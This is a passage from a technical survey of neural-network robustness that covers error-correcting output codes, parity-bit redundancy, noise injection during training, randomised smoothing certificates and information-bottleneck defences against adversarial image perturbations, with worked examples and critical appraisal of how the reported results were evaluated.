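Under attacks with full access to the networks, Song and colleagues reported accuracies up to 14.8 percentage points higher than those of Verma and Swami's method on MNIST and up to 17.4 points higher on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network had 78.8% fewer parameters, so its gain did not come from size. But these gains are weak evidence of robustness, because Verma and Swami's defence later failed and both results come from well-known attacks rather than attacks designed for the new method.

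Adding the code to adversarial training improved accuracy on attacked images by about 18 points over adversarial training alone. This result is more useful because it compares the method with a stronger defence, though the figure again comes from Song and colleagues' own tests.

### How shared errors limit a code

In *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) calculated how much correlated errors weaken an output code. They studied random errors in the binary classifiers' probability estimates, not attacks. In their model, Gaussian noise shifts the log-odds of each estimate, log(p/(1 − p)) for an estimated probability p. They measured excess error, meaning how much more often the coded classifier is wrong than the best possible classifier.

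If the noise is independent from bit to bit, excess error falls exponentially as the codewords move apart. Kumoi and colleagues found the exact rate for a family of codes in which all codewords are equally far apart. One code in the family has a column for every pair of classes, separating that pair from the rest. As the number of classes grows, the excess error shrinks roughly like e^(−Ed), where d is the distance between codewords and

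E = (1/8σ²) ln² [θ₁(1 − θ₂) / ((1 − θ₁)θ₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the true probabilities of the two most likely classes. If θ₁ is 50%, θ₂ is 25% and σ is 1, then E is about 0.15, so the excess error halves with every 4.6 places of extra distance.

Correlated noise is sometimes harmless. In these codes, noise that shifts every bit's log-odds by the same amount changes every class's score equally, so the answer stays the same. Noise tied to particular classes is more harmful. For example, an unusual tulip may disturb every binary classifier that has tulips on its "1" side. The effective distance between codewords then can't exceed 2 divided by the variance of this class noise, however long the code is.

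In one of Kumoi and colleagues' examples, the class noise has a variance of 0.2. Codes with distances of 6, 12 and 24 then work only as well as codes with distances of 5, 6.7 and 8 would under independent noise of the same total variance. These lower figures are the codes' effective distances, which cannot exceed 10 in this example. An attack that moves an image from one class towards another may well cause such class-related errors, but the theorem does not cover attacks.

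Kumoi and colleagues trained simple binary classifiers to predict the bits, all using the same features that a single pretrained network extracted from real images. With 12 classes from CIFAR-100, they estimated that excess error fell from 5.1 percentage points at a minimum distance of 1 to 0.09 points at about 85. Most of the improvement came before the distance reached 36.

The code based on groups of three classes had codewords 2.5 to 4.5 times as far apart as the code based on pairs, but its error rate was 0.2 points higher. In a related test with known class probabilities, its average effective distance was at most 4% greater, which helps explain why the extra bits brought no gain.

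Redundancy mattered more with 256 classes from ImageNet. The shortest possible code, with eight bits, misclassified 87.1% of images. The code based on pairs misclassified 12.8%, compared with 15.6% for an ordinary classifier using the same features. However, the pairwise code needed 32,640 binary classifiers, one for every pair of classes.

### Redundancy in the input

An output code can correct errors only after they have passed through the whole network. Lu and colleagues note that this gives limited protection against faults in stored weights, which can build up from layer to layer. Their parity checks act on the weights instead. In *CodNN*, Raviv, Jain and colleagues (2020) add redundancy to a neuron's input and a connection to use it. They designed the code for inputs or connections that disappear or reverse their sign.

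Their example is a neuron with three inputs, each either 1 or −1. It calculates x₁ + x₂ − x₃ and outputs 1 if the result is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. For the inputs 1, −1 and 1, the sum is −1, so the output is −1. If the connection from x₂ fails and contributes 0, the sum becomes 0 and the neuron wrongly outputs 1.

Raviv and colleagues add a fourth input, r = x₁x₂x₃, with a weight of 1. This is a parity bit for inputs of 1 and −1. In the example, r is −1 and the full sum is −2. Losing x₂ now changes the sum to −1, and the output is still correct. The same thing happens for all eight possible inputs:

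| Original sum | Parity bit r | New sum | New sum after losing any one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 or 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 or 3 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 or −3 |
| −3 | 1 | −2 | −1 or −3 |

The parity bit keeps the sum at least 2 away from zero, and losing one input changes it by only 1. Raviv and colleagues proved that one extra bit, the fewest any code could use, is enough for a neuron with any number of inputs, as long as its inputs and weights are all 1 or −1. The sign of the new connection depends on the neuron's other weights and its threshold. Copying every input would give the same guarantee but require n extra bits for n inputs.

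Unlike the output codes, this code has a guarantee that holds even if an attacker chooses which input to erase. But with 1,000 inputs, one parity bit still protects against only one erasure. Reversing an input changes the sum by 2, which can turn −2 into 0 and cause an error. The theorem also doesn't cover an attack that slightly changes every pixel of an ordinary photograph. Raviv and colleagues extended the method to neurons with other weights, but it beats copying only when the weights are small enough.

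Someone also has to add the parity bit before the damage occurs. Raviv and colleagues imagine printing extra markings on a stop sign so that a car can still recognise it when a sticker covers part of it. This isn't possible for natural objects such as tulips.

One proposal is to add a parity gate to each layer of a network to calculate a parity bit from the layer's outputs. This protects against a lost connection to the next layer, but not against a neuron that produces the wrong value, because the gate would calculate the parity bit from the wrong value.

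## Adding noise during training and prediction

Adding noise to a neural network can make it more robust, even though noise can only remove information about the input. A classifier may rely on a few fragile details when the image contains more reliable evidence elsewhere, and noise during training makes those details less useful. Noise during prediction can mask an attacker's small change, whose form is unknown, with a larger random disturbance whose probabilities the designer chose.

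### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

A common training method adds fresh random noise to each example every time the network trains on it. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) derives the effect of this noise when it is small. For a network with one output y(x) and a target t, the error is ½(y − t)². The noise adds an independent random amount ξᵢ, with mean 0 and variance η², to each input xᵢ.

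1. Close to x, the output is approximately

y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + Σ ξᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ ΣΣ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

2. Put this into the error and average over the noise. Each ξᵢ averages to zero, each ξᵢ² to η², and the product of two different ones to zero. Ignoring higher powers of the noise, this leaves

½(y − t)² + ½η² Σ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + ½η² (y − t) Σ ∂²y/∂xᵢ²

3. With plenty of data and a flexible network, the best output at x is the average target there, apart from a correction of order η². The difference y − t therefore averages to almost zero, and the last term becomes negligible. (Bishop's paper gives this term half the coefficient, which doesn't affect the result.)

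4. What remains is the ordinary error plus ½η² Σ (∂y/∂xᵢ)².

The slope ∂y/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes with one input. Training with a little noise is equivalent to training on clean data with a penalty on the network's sensitivity, as measured by these slopes. Mathematicians call this kind of smoothness penalty Tikhonov regularisation.

The penalty encourages a network to use redundancy already in its input. Suppose two inputs carry the same signal and the network should output that signal. Weights of 1 and 0 do this perfectly on clean data, and so do weights of ½ and ½. The squared slopes add up to 1 in the first case and ½ in the second, so training with noise favors the second solution. The network then averages the two copies, much as a receiver combines the copies in a repetition code.

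The best weights in this example are exactly 1/(2 + η²) each. With a noise variance of 0.01, they are almost ½. With a variance of 1, they are ⅓, so the network outputs only two thirds of the correct value when its input is clean. Training with heavy noise produces the best rule for noisy inputs, but that rule may be wrong for clean ones.

Bishop derived a similar penalty for a classifier that outputs a probability y. In terms of the log-odds a, it is ½η² y(1 − y) Σ (∂a/∂xᵢ)². The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when y is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when the classifier is 99% confident. The penalty is therefore small for examples that the network already classifies with confidence, even if their log-odds are just as sensitive to the input.

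*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) also describes the effect of Gaussian noise as a penalty on first derivatives. The argument applies only to small disturbances, so it doesn't cover every kind of noise. For example, dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, can change a unit's value completely. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) concludes that several attempts to express dropout as a penalty on the original error are ill-founded.

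### Training on one noise and testing on another

Shannon remarked that redundancy has to suit the noise, and something similar is true of training. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on photographs from 16 categories such as dog, car and chair, using one kind of distortion for each copy. Each copy classified images with that distortion more accurately than people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second.

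The skill did not carry over to other kinds of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise looks much like uniform noise to a person. Uniform noise shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount within fixed limits. But a network trained on either type performed close to chance on the other.

Training on a wider variety of distortions hardly helped networks handle noise they hadn't trained on. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight kinds of image, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both did well on everything they had trained on, but were right about 11% to 14% of the time on the noise left out. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

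Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise need different treatment, because a decoder that is ideal for one can be poor for the other. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels all have a true brightness of 0.5. If salt-and-pepper noise turns two of them white, their average rises to 0.61 but their median is still 0.5. With uniform noise, the average is the better estimate, because the median has about 2.5 times the variance of the average.

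Part of the failure on uniform noise may come from an unfamiliar combination of image changes. Geirhos and colleagues added this noise only after turning the images grey and reducing their contrast to 30%. The training data without uniform noise included grey images and low-contrast images, but none that combined either change with added noise.

#### Milder noise transfers better

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify clean photographs and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. They also tuned the strength of the noise, and pointed out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise.

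They tested the network on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It contains ImageNet photographs damaged by noise, blur, weather effects such as snow, and digital faults such as JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Tuned Gaussian noise alone beat almost all earlier defences for this network, and the improvement extended to kinds of damage that were absent from its training.

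Bishop's result suggests a possible reason the two studies disagree. Mild noise acts mostly as a general penalty on sensitivity, which should help with many disturbances, whereas strong noise forces the network to learn a decoder for that particular noise. Other differences could also explain the disagreement, since Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network and used different tests.

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second network. They trained the two networks against each other, so that the second learned to produce the random patterns that most increased the classifier's errors. This raised accuracy further, on other kinds of damage as well as on noise. At first the second network generated each pixel's noise independently. When it was allowed to produce patterns spanning three pixels by three, the classifier also got better at recognising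 objects in snow, which looks similar to those patterns. The match between training noise and test noise therefore still mattered, even though the method transferred well.

#### Images from the web

Many recent image models train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. These models score much better on ImageNet-C, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, doubt that this shows the models can handle unfamiliar damage. The researchers searched LAION-400M, a widely used web collection, and easily found blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures like those in the benchmark. A good score may just mean that the model trained on the kinds of damage in the test.

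Li and colleagues therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models on 16 categories. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on ImageNet-C but was much lower on the new distortions. Among nine models trained on web images, scores on the new distortions had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks.

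However, a distortion may be hard because it destroys more of the information about the object, not because it is unfamiliar, in which case no amount of training would restore accuracy. Li and colleagues tuned the strongest distortions until either people or one model could only guess, so low scores are partly built into the test. Their measure of distance between image collections is better evidence that the new images are unfamiliar. The distance was about 70 between LAION and the new images and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

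They also tested 19 people under controlled conditions. In the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, people had coped better than networks with nearly every distortion. On the new distortions, the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers, and familiarity with the distortions is unlikely to explain all of this change. The tests also included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are old models by 2026 standards, so their scores probably underestimate what current commercial systems can do.

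### Learning a clean rule from noisy inputs

Training data often contain accidental noise. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer can learn an exact rule from noisy inputs. They generated random binary strings, labelled each one by a fixed rule, and then flipped some of the digits without changing the label. They trained the transformer only on these noisy strings and tested whether it had learned the rule for noise-free ones.

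Even a perfect learner may fail this test, because the best rule for predicting labels from noisy strings can differ from the true rule. For example, suppose the true rule outputs 1 when at least two of four digits are 1, and noise flips each digit 32% of the time. If the noisy string is 1000, the true rule gives 0, but the original string had at least two 1s in 54% of such cases, so predicting 1 is better. The best predictor for noisy strings outputs 0 only for 0000. It is right on 70.2% of noisy strings, compared with 68.0% for the true rule, but it is wrong on four of the 16 clean strings.

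The noisy-data rule in this example is also simpler. Peters and colleagues measure simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of digits whose flipping would change the answer. Sensitivity is 1.5 for the true rule and 0.5 for the noisy-data rule. They prove that for random rules on many digits, the best predictor for noisy data has lower sensitivity than the true rule on average, though not in every case. Bishop's penalty suggests a similar result.

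On 3,200 randomly generated rules, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but typically failed to learn the clean rule. They did well on two standard test problems, the majority of an odd number of digits and the parity of a few digits, where the clean rule is also the best predictor for noisy strings. Earlier successes on such problems could therefore give too favourable an impression of how well transformers learn clean rules.

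Much of this failure is unavoidable for any method that minimises error on the noisy data. To isolate the network's own bias towards simple rules, Peters and colleagues built a task in which the true rule and a much simpler one predict noisy data almost equally well. Transformers learned the simpler rule. With an extra training term that rewarded sensitivity, they could learn the true rule, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. The same term failed when the true rule was the majority of four digits, a case where the wrong rule predicts noisy data clearly better.

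The networks usually had only tens of thousands of parameters, and the effect needs a lot of noise. At flip rates below about 10%, the true rule was usually also the best predictor. Peters and colleagues suggest that errors in text could similarly stop language models from learning exact skills such as arithmetic, but they didn't test this, and ordinary text is far less noisy than their strings.

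### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also produce a guarantee against an attacker. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact guarantee for a method that earlier researchers had proposed. It turns any classifier into a new one that votes:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
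2. Run the original classifier on all the copies.
3. Answer with the class that wins the most votes.
4. Use the winner's share of the votes to calculate a certified radius, which is the size of perturbation up to which the majority answer provably can't change.

If the winning class has probability p under the noise, the radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Ford and colleagues used this same formula to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error, with p as the share of noisy inputs that the network classified correctly. With σ = 0.5 and a winning probability of 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With a probability of 0.99, it is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. A class that wins with half of the votes has a radius of zero. When the runner-up's probability p₂ is known to be less than 1 − p, a larger radius of ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) applies.

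#### Why the vote can't change

An attacker who moves the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the perturbation is short compared with the noise, the old cloud and the new one overlap heavily, so most of the votes can't change. Cohen and colleagues found the classifier for which the winner loses the most votes. It is a linear one, with its boundary at right angles to the perturbation, and for a perturbation of length L the winner's probability falls to

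Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ)

With noise of 0.5 and a starting probability of 90% for the top class, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower that probability to 61%, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 50%. These are the worst cases for any classifier with the same starting probability, so the guarantee holds however complicated the network is.

The guarantee covers only the vote, so the original network may still misclassify inputs much closer to the image, as long as few noisy copies land on them.

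As in Shannon's theorem, the noise probabilities are known, because the designer chooses the noise. The classifier can therefore train on exactly the kind of noise added during prediction. The attacker's perturbation shifts this noise only slightly.

#### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can calculate the winning class's exact probability for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its probability. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the network assigns 90,000 of the 100,000 copies to that class, using the lower limit instead of 90% reduces the radius in the example only from 0.64 to 0.63.

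Certifying a large radius takes many samples. With noise of 0.5, a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of only 0.75, and a unanimous vote of 100,000 certifies 1.9. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, also use repeated noisy runs to put an upper limit on a network's error, but their limit applies to random noise of a set strength and doesn't cover deliberately chosen perturbations.

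Cohen and colleagues applied their method to ImageNet. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. The last column shows how much each value would change, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, if the certified perturbation were spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

| Certified radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Change per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
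| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.3 levels |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.7 levels |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3 levels |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0 levels |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the vote classifies correctly with at least the stated radius. Unlike robust accuracy, it doesn't depend on how good an attack is.

#### A denoiser as a decoder

An ordinary classifier does badly on images with this much noise. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, but it is also possible to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did this by combining an existing classifier with an existing diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise from pictures. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, they reported a certified accuracy of 71%, compared with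 49% for Cohen and colleagues.

The denoiser acts as a decoder. It uses the regularities of natural images to produce a plausible original from a damaged image, as a reader uses the regularities of English to make sense of a damaged telegram. It can't restore lost information, but it helps because the classifier was built for clean images and makes poor use of the information that remains in noisy ones. Some of the gain comes from using a stronger classifier, so the difference between the two certified accuracies doesn't measure the effect of the denoiser alone.

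The guarantee applies to any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier, so it needs no new proof. If the denoiser adds a wrong detail, the vote may be wrong or the radius may be small, but the certificate remains valid.

#### What the guarantee costs

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies and was right 65% of the time. The system gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close, but this fell to 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker could make the system often give no answer by altering images so that the vote is nearly tied.

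More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. In the table, accuracy on clean images falls from 67% to 44% as the noise increases from 0.25 to 1. This trade-off is less severe for higher-resolution images, because averaging over neighbouring pixels still reveals the object despite the noise.

The guarantee is weakest when an attacker may change every pixel slightly. A radius of 1 covers changing one value by 255 levels or 1,000 values by about 8 levels each. But a change of one level to all 150,528 values has a length of 1.5, and a change of 8 levels to all of them has a length of 12. The certificates in the table therefore guarantee almost nothing against the many attacks that make small changes to every pixel.

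A better proof using the same information can't fix this, because Cohen and colleagues showed that for any perturbation longer than the radius, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer. They hoped that other kinds of noise might suit other kinds of attack.

### Noise inside the network

Biological neurons respond a little differently each time they receive the same stimulus. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) added this variability to image classifiers by replacing the first layers with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex. The model's units respond to edges of particular orientations and sizes, and the model adds random noise to their responses. On a combined score for adversarial perturbations and common image corruptions, they reported an improvement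 of 18% over the original networks and 3% over the best competing methods.

It is hard to tell how much of such an improvement is real. Most attacks follow the network's gradients, which differ from run to run when the network is noisy. An attack that follows a single noisy gradient may step in the wrong directions and miss a harmful perturbation close to the input, so the network looks robust when it isn't. Averaging the gradients over many runs corrects this, but a test may still use too few runs.

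Noise can make a test misleading even when the attacker knows the gradient perfectly. Suppose a linear classifier's boundary is 0.5 away from an image, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 moves the image towards or away from it. Without noise, a perturbation of length 0.6 towards the boundary always fools the classifier. With noise, a single run gives the right answer 34% of the time, so a tester would report 34% accuracy instead of zero. The boundary hasn't moved, and an attacker who can submit the image three times will succeed at least once 96% of the time. The noise also makes the classifier misclassify the clean image in 2.3% of runs.

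Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, doesn't change a linear classifier's answers. Smoothing can only help a network whose errors lie in small pockets near the image, where too few noisy copies land to change the vote. Real networks seem to have such pockets. In Ford and colleagues' panda photograph, an attack found an error at a distance of 0.024. If at least 99% of the noisy copies were still correct at the paper's noise level of 0.08, the vote would stay correct up to a distance of 0.19.

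Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, compared the internal signals that clean and attacked images produce. In networks with internal noise, the two sets of signals overlapped, which makes it harder for later layers to respond to the attack. They found a similar benefit in networks that process sound. The same noise also blurred differences that the networks needed for ordinary classification, which reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

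The overlap is evidence that noise does more than make the attack's gradients unreliable. But the overlap depends on which perturbations the attack found, and a stronger attack might find others that stand out from the noise. A more convincing test would attack the majority answer over many runs, using gradients also averaged over many runs, and compare the smallest successful perturbation with the smallest for the same network without noise.

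## Whether compressing a representation makes it robust

Noise inside a network limits how much information about the input reaches the later layers. Some researchers deliberately train networks to discard as much of that information as possible. They argue that if a layer's representation, Z, the set of values it passes on, carried only the label, a perturbation that leaves the true label unchanged would have nothing in Z to change. This compression loses information permanently, unlike the reversible recoding that Barlow proposed.

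### The information bottleneck and its variants

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999. For an input X with label Y, the aim is to find the representation that minimises

−I(Y;Z) + β I(X;Z)

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second adds a cost of β for every bit about the input.

Suppose an input consists of eight independent binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first digit is the label, and the other seven are nuisance digits, which carry no information about it. The table compares three representations, with β set to 0.1.

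| What Z keeps | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Bits beyond the label | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight digits | 8 | 1 | 7 | −0.2 |
| The label digit | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any β between 0 and 1, the best representation Z keeps only the label digit. Above 1, the penalty for keeping even that digit exceeds the benefit, so the best representation is empty. When Z holds only the label digit, an attacker can flip all seven nuisance digits without changing Z.

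Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large network and real images. In 2017 Alemi and colleagues introduced an approximation, the variational information bottleneck. The bottleneck layer computes a mean and a standard deviation for each of its units, and Z is a random sample from the resulting Gaussian distribution, p(z|x). Training minimises the average of

−log q(y|z) + β log [p(z|x)/q(z)]

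Here q(y|z) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, and q(z) is the same Gaussian distribution for every input. The average of the second logarithm is at least I(X;Z), so keeping that average small also keeps the mutual information small.

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, pointed out that I(X;Z) includes the bits about the label, so the original objective rewards and penalises the same bits. His version penalises only the excess:

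I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Y;Z), where I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z)

The fourth column of the table shows the excess. The two objectives have the same solution when γ = 1/β − 1, so they differ mainly in practice. To estimate the excess, the variational form replaces q(z) with a separate distribution for each label, q(z|y). If the excess reaches zero and the classifier is as good as possible, Z contains exactly the information needed to predict the label.

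Fischer proposed, as a hypothesis to test, that compressing a representation makes it robust, but he did not derive this. He reasoned that a compressed representation weights each feature of the input by its importance for the label, so an attacker who relies on an unimportant feature would have to change it a great deal to succeed.

### Promising results and stronger attacks

Fischer trained 60 classifiers on Fashion MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, varying only the training objective and the amount of compression. None was trained on attacked images. The more compressed networks were better at resisting an attack called projected gradient descent. Another attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the network, succeeded every time against the ordinary network but 35.8% of the time against the one trained with the conditional entropy bottleneck at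 γ = 1.

On CIFAR-10, a larger network with the same objective correctly classified 97.51% of clean photographs, compared with 87.3% for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. It was also more accurate under attack for most perturbation sizes. The adversarially trained network did better only against attacks that could change every value by between 2 and 7 brightness levels out of 255.

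These attacks took only seven steps. Fischer argued that his network wasn't just hiding its gradients, because it resisted perturbations made for other networks even better than those made for it. But perturbations made for other networks may miss a network's own weak points, so they are a poor substitute for an adaptive attack.

Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) repeated this kind of test with stronger attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. They first tested variational bottleneck networks on handwritten digits. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by half the brightness range can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier should be right more than about 10% of the time. The compressed networks scored higher than that under a one-step attack, so the attack was missing perturbations that would have worked.

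They then ran a 40-step attack from many random starting points, changing each pixel by at most 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. As the number of starting points grew, the accuracy of the compressed networks fell to zero. With a limit of 0.1 and enough starting points, the compressed networks could turn out less robust than ordinary ones.

On CIFAR-10, a standard 20-step attack was so unreliable that some undefended networks scored above the 45.8% that Madry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. Under a mixture of stronger attacks, the undefended networks scored zero. The scores of networks trained with the conditional entropy bottleneck varied widely with the random seed, and the best was 15.8%.

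Korshunova and colleagues called their results inconclusive. Compression may have helped a little, since some of the compressed networks did clearly better than the ordinary ones. But even the 15.8% may be too high, because the network's error hardly changed around the test images, so the attack had little to guide it. Their network was also smaller than Fischer's, so they did not directly test his best result. The early evidence is still not enough to claim that compression rivals adversarial training.

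### What mutual information leaves out

Any vulnerable classifier is a counterexample to the simplest form of the claim. Suppose Z is the classifier's final answer, which contains only the name of a class. An attack can still change it from "tulip" to "rose". In the eight-digit example, Z holds the true label for every possible input, including the altered ones, but a real network learns its rule from examples and may put the wrong label in Z when an image changes slightly. Requiring the correct label for every altered image assumes the robustness that compression should provide.

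A more basic problem is that mutual information does not depend on the distance between inputs. In a string of 101 random binary digits, parity is whether the number of 1s is even or odd, and majority is whether there are more 1s than 0s. The two possible values of each are equally likely, so each carries exactly one bit of information about the string. If the task is to predict either one and Z holds that value, the compression is perfect.

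| Change to the string | Chance that parity changes | Chance that majority changes |
|---|---|---|
| One digit flips at random | 100% | 8% |
| An attacker picks one digit to flip | 100% | 16% |
| Each digit flips with 1% probability | 44% | 5% |

An attacker needs to flip about 4.5 digits on average to change the majority. The information bottleneck can't measure this difference in robustness, because randomly reassigning the strings to different inputs would keep every mutual information the same but change most of the distances between inputs.

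The objective can even favour fragile information. In an appendix, Korshunova and colleagues used a test problem from Tsipras and colleagues in which the label is 1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the other 100 features is 0.3 times the label plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of these predicts the label only weakly, but the sign of their sum matches it 99.87% of the time.

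A one-bit representation could hold either the first feature or the sign of the sum. Both retain one bit of information about the input. The first feature provides 0.71 bits about the label and the sign of the sum provides 0.985, so the sign of the sum scores better on the bottleneck objective at every value of β. Shifting each weak feature by 0.6 makes the sign of the sum wrong 99.87% of the time, but a shift of the same size can't change the sign of the first feature. This is an extreme case, because the shift makes the 100 weak features look exactly like those of the other class. It still shows that discarding information irrelevant to the label doesn't remove evidence that is useful but easy to alter.

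Trained networks didn't follow this calculation exactly. The variational bottleneck was more robust than an ordinary linear classifier on this problem, but only if its internal noise stayed on during the test. In a simpler problem, the sign of one feature always matched the label, and the sign of a second matched it only 90% of the time. The best one-bit representation would use the first feature alone. The trained bottleneck also used the second, which had a much smaller range, and an attack on that feature succeeded. Training may therefore fail to find the robust solution even when that solution is also the most compressed.

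#### Measuring compression in a network without noise

Mutual information is also the wrong penalty for an ordinary deterministic network. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that if the units' activations never level off, almost any weights give the same I(X;Z), so training cannot reduce it.

The variational bottleneck avoids this by adding noise to Z. The penalty limits how many groups of inputs Z can distinguish through the noise, but not how abruptly Z changes between groups. A network could place nearly all tulips in one region and nearly all roses in another, with a sudden jump between them. The network would be almost flat around most images, so an attack would have little slope to follow, even if the jump was close. This would explain the flat surfaces that Korshunova and colleagues saw, although they didn't establish the cause.

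### Measures that depend on distance

Some later methods use a measure of dependence that takes distances into account. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced mutual information with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Roughly, HSIC measures whether pairs of examples with similar inputs also have similar representations. For inputs and representations, Wang and colleagues measured similarity with a Gaussian function of distance, so that closer pairs count as more similar. They trained the network to minimise

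classification error + λₓ Σ HSIC(X,Zⱼ) − λᵧ Σ HSIC(Y,Zⱼ)

where the sums run over the layers and the two λs set the strength of each term. The first sum penalises dependence on the input and the second rewards dependence on the label.

Penalising HSIC with the input can favour the less robust representation, even though HSIC takes the distance between inputs into account. Similar strings of digits usually have the same majority, but their overall similarity is almost no guide to whether they have the same parity. The HSIC between a string and its majority is therefore much higher than between the string and its parity. If both predicted the label equally well, the penalty would favour parity, although it is more fragile.

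Wang and colleagues gave a proof that a low HSIC limits how much an attacker can change the output on average, assuming Gaussian inputs. The proof has a gap where it bounds the average slope of the output and then treats this as a bound on the average steepness. An output that rises and falls sharply many times can have an average slope near zero and still be very sensitive to small changes in the input.

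The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The attack took 20 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | HSIC with input | HSIC with label | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.45 | 4.76 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| Label term added | 43.71 | 8.93 | 95.50% | 1.90% |
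| Both terms added | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35% | 34.85% |

Adding the input penalty to the label term greatly improved accuracy under attack. But the most robust network depended more on its input than the ordinary network did, so low dependence on the input can't explain its robustness. Wang and colleagues attributed the result to the combination of the two terms. On handwritten digits, the same method reached only 8.33% accuracy under attack, no better than guessing.

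The 34.85% figure needs caution because ordinary networks also looked robust under a 20-step attack in Korshunova and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues' method still did better than other bottleneck methods under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, though they described the gain without adversarial training as modest. Adding their two terms to three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.05 to 1.5 percentage points, from starting values between 43% and 53%. The improvement is probably real in several of these cases, but adversarial training provided nearly all of the robustness.

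HSIC can also track how a representation changes during training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported that networks first gain information about the label and then compress information about the input. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work had found this compression only in networks with tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs. With the HSIC penalty, it also appeared in networks without such units. Because the penalty directly encourages compression, this result isn't evidence that ordinary networks compress without it.

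*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes a method that penalises sensitivity as well as information. The sensitivity penalty is based on Fisher information, which here measures how sharply the distribution of Z changes when the input changes slightly. It resembles the penalty that Bishop derived from training with noise.

Yu, Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Learning Shared Information*, let the attack decide what to discard. If x is a clean image and x′ is its attacked version, the information in the representation z splits into

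I(x;z) = I(x;z|x′) + I(x;x′) − I(x;x′|z)

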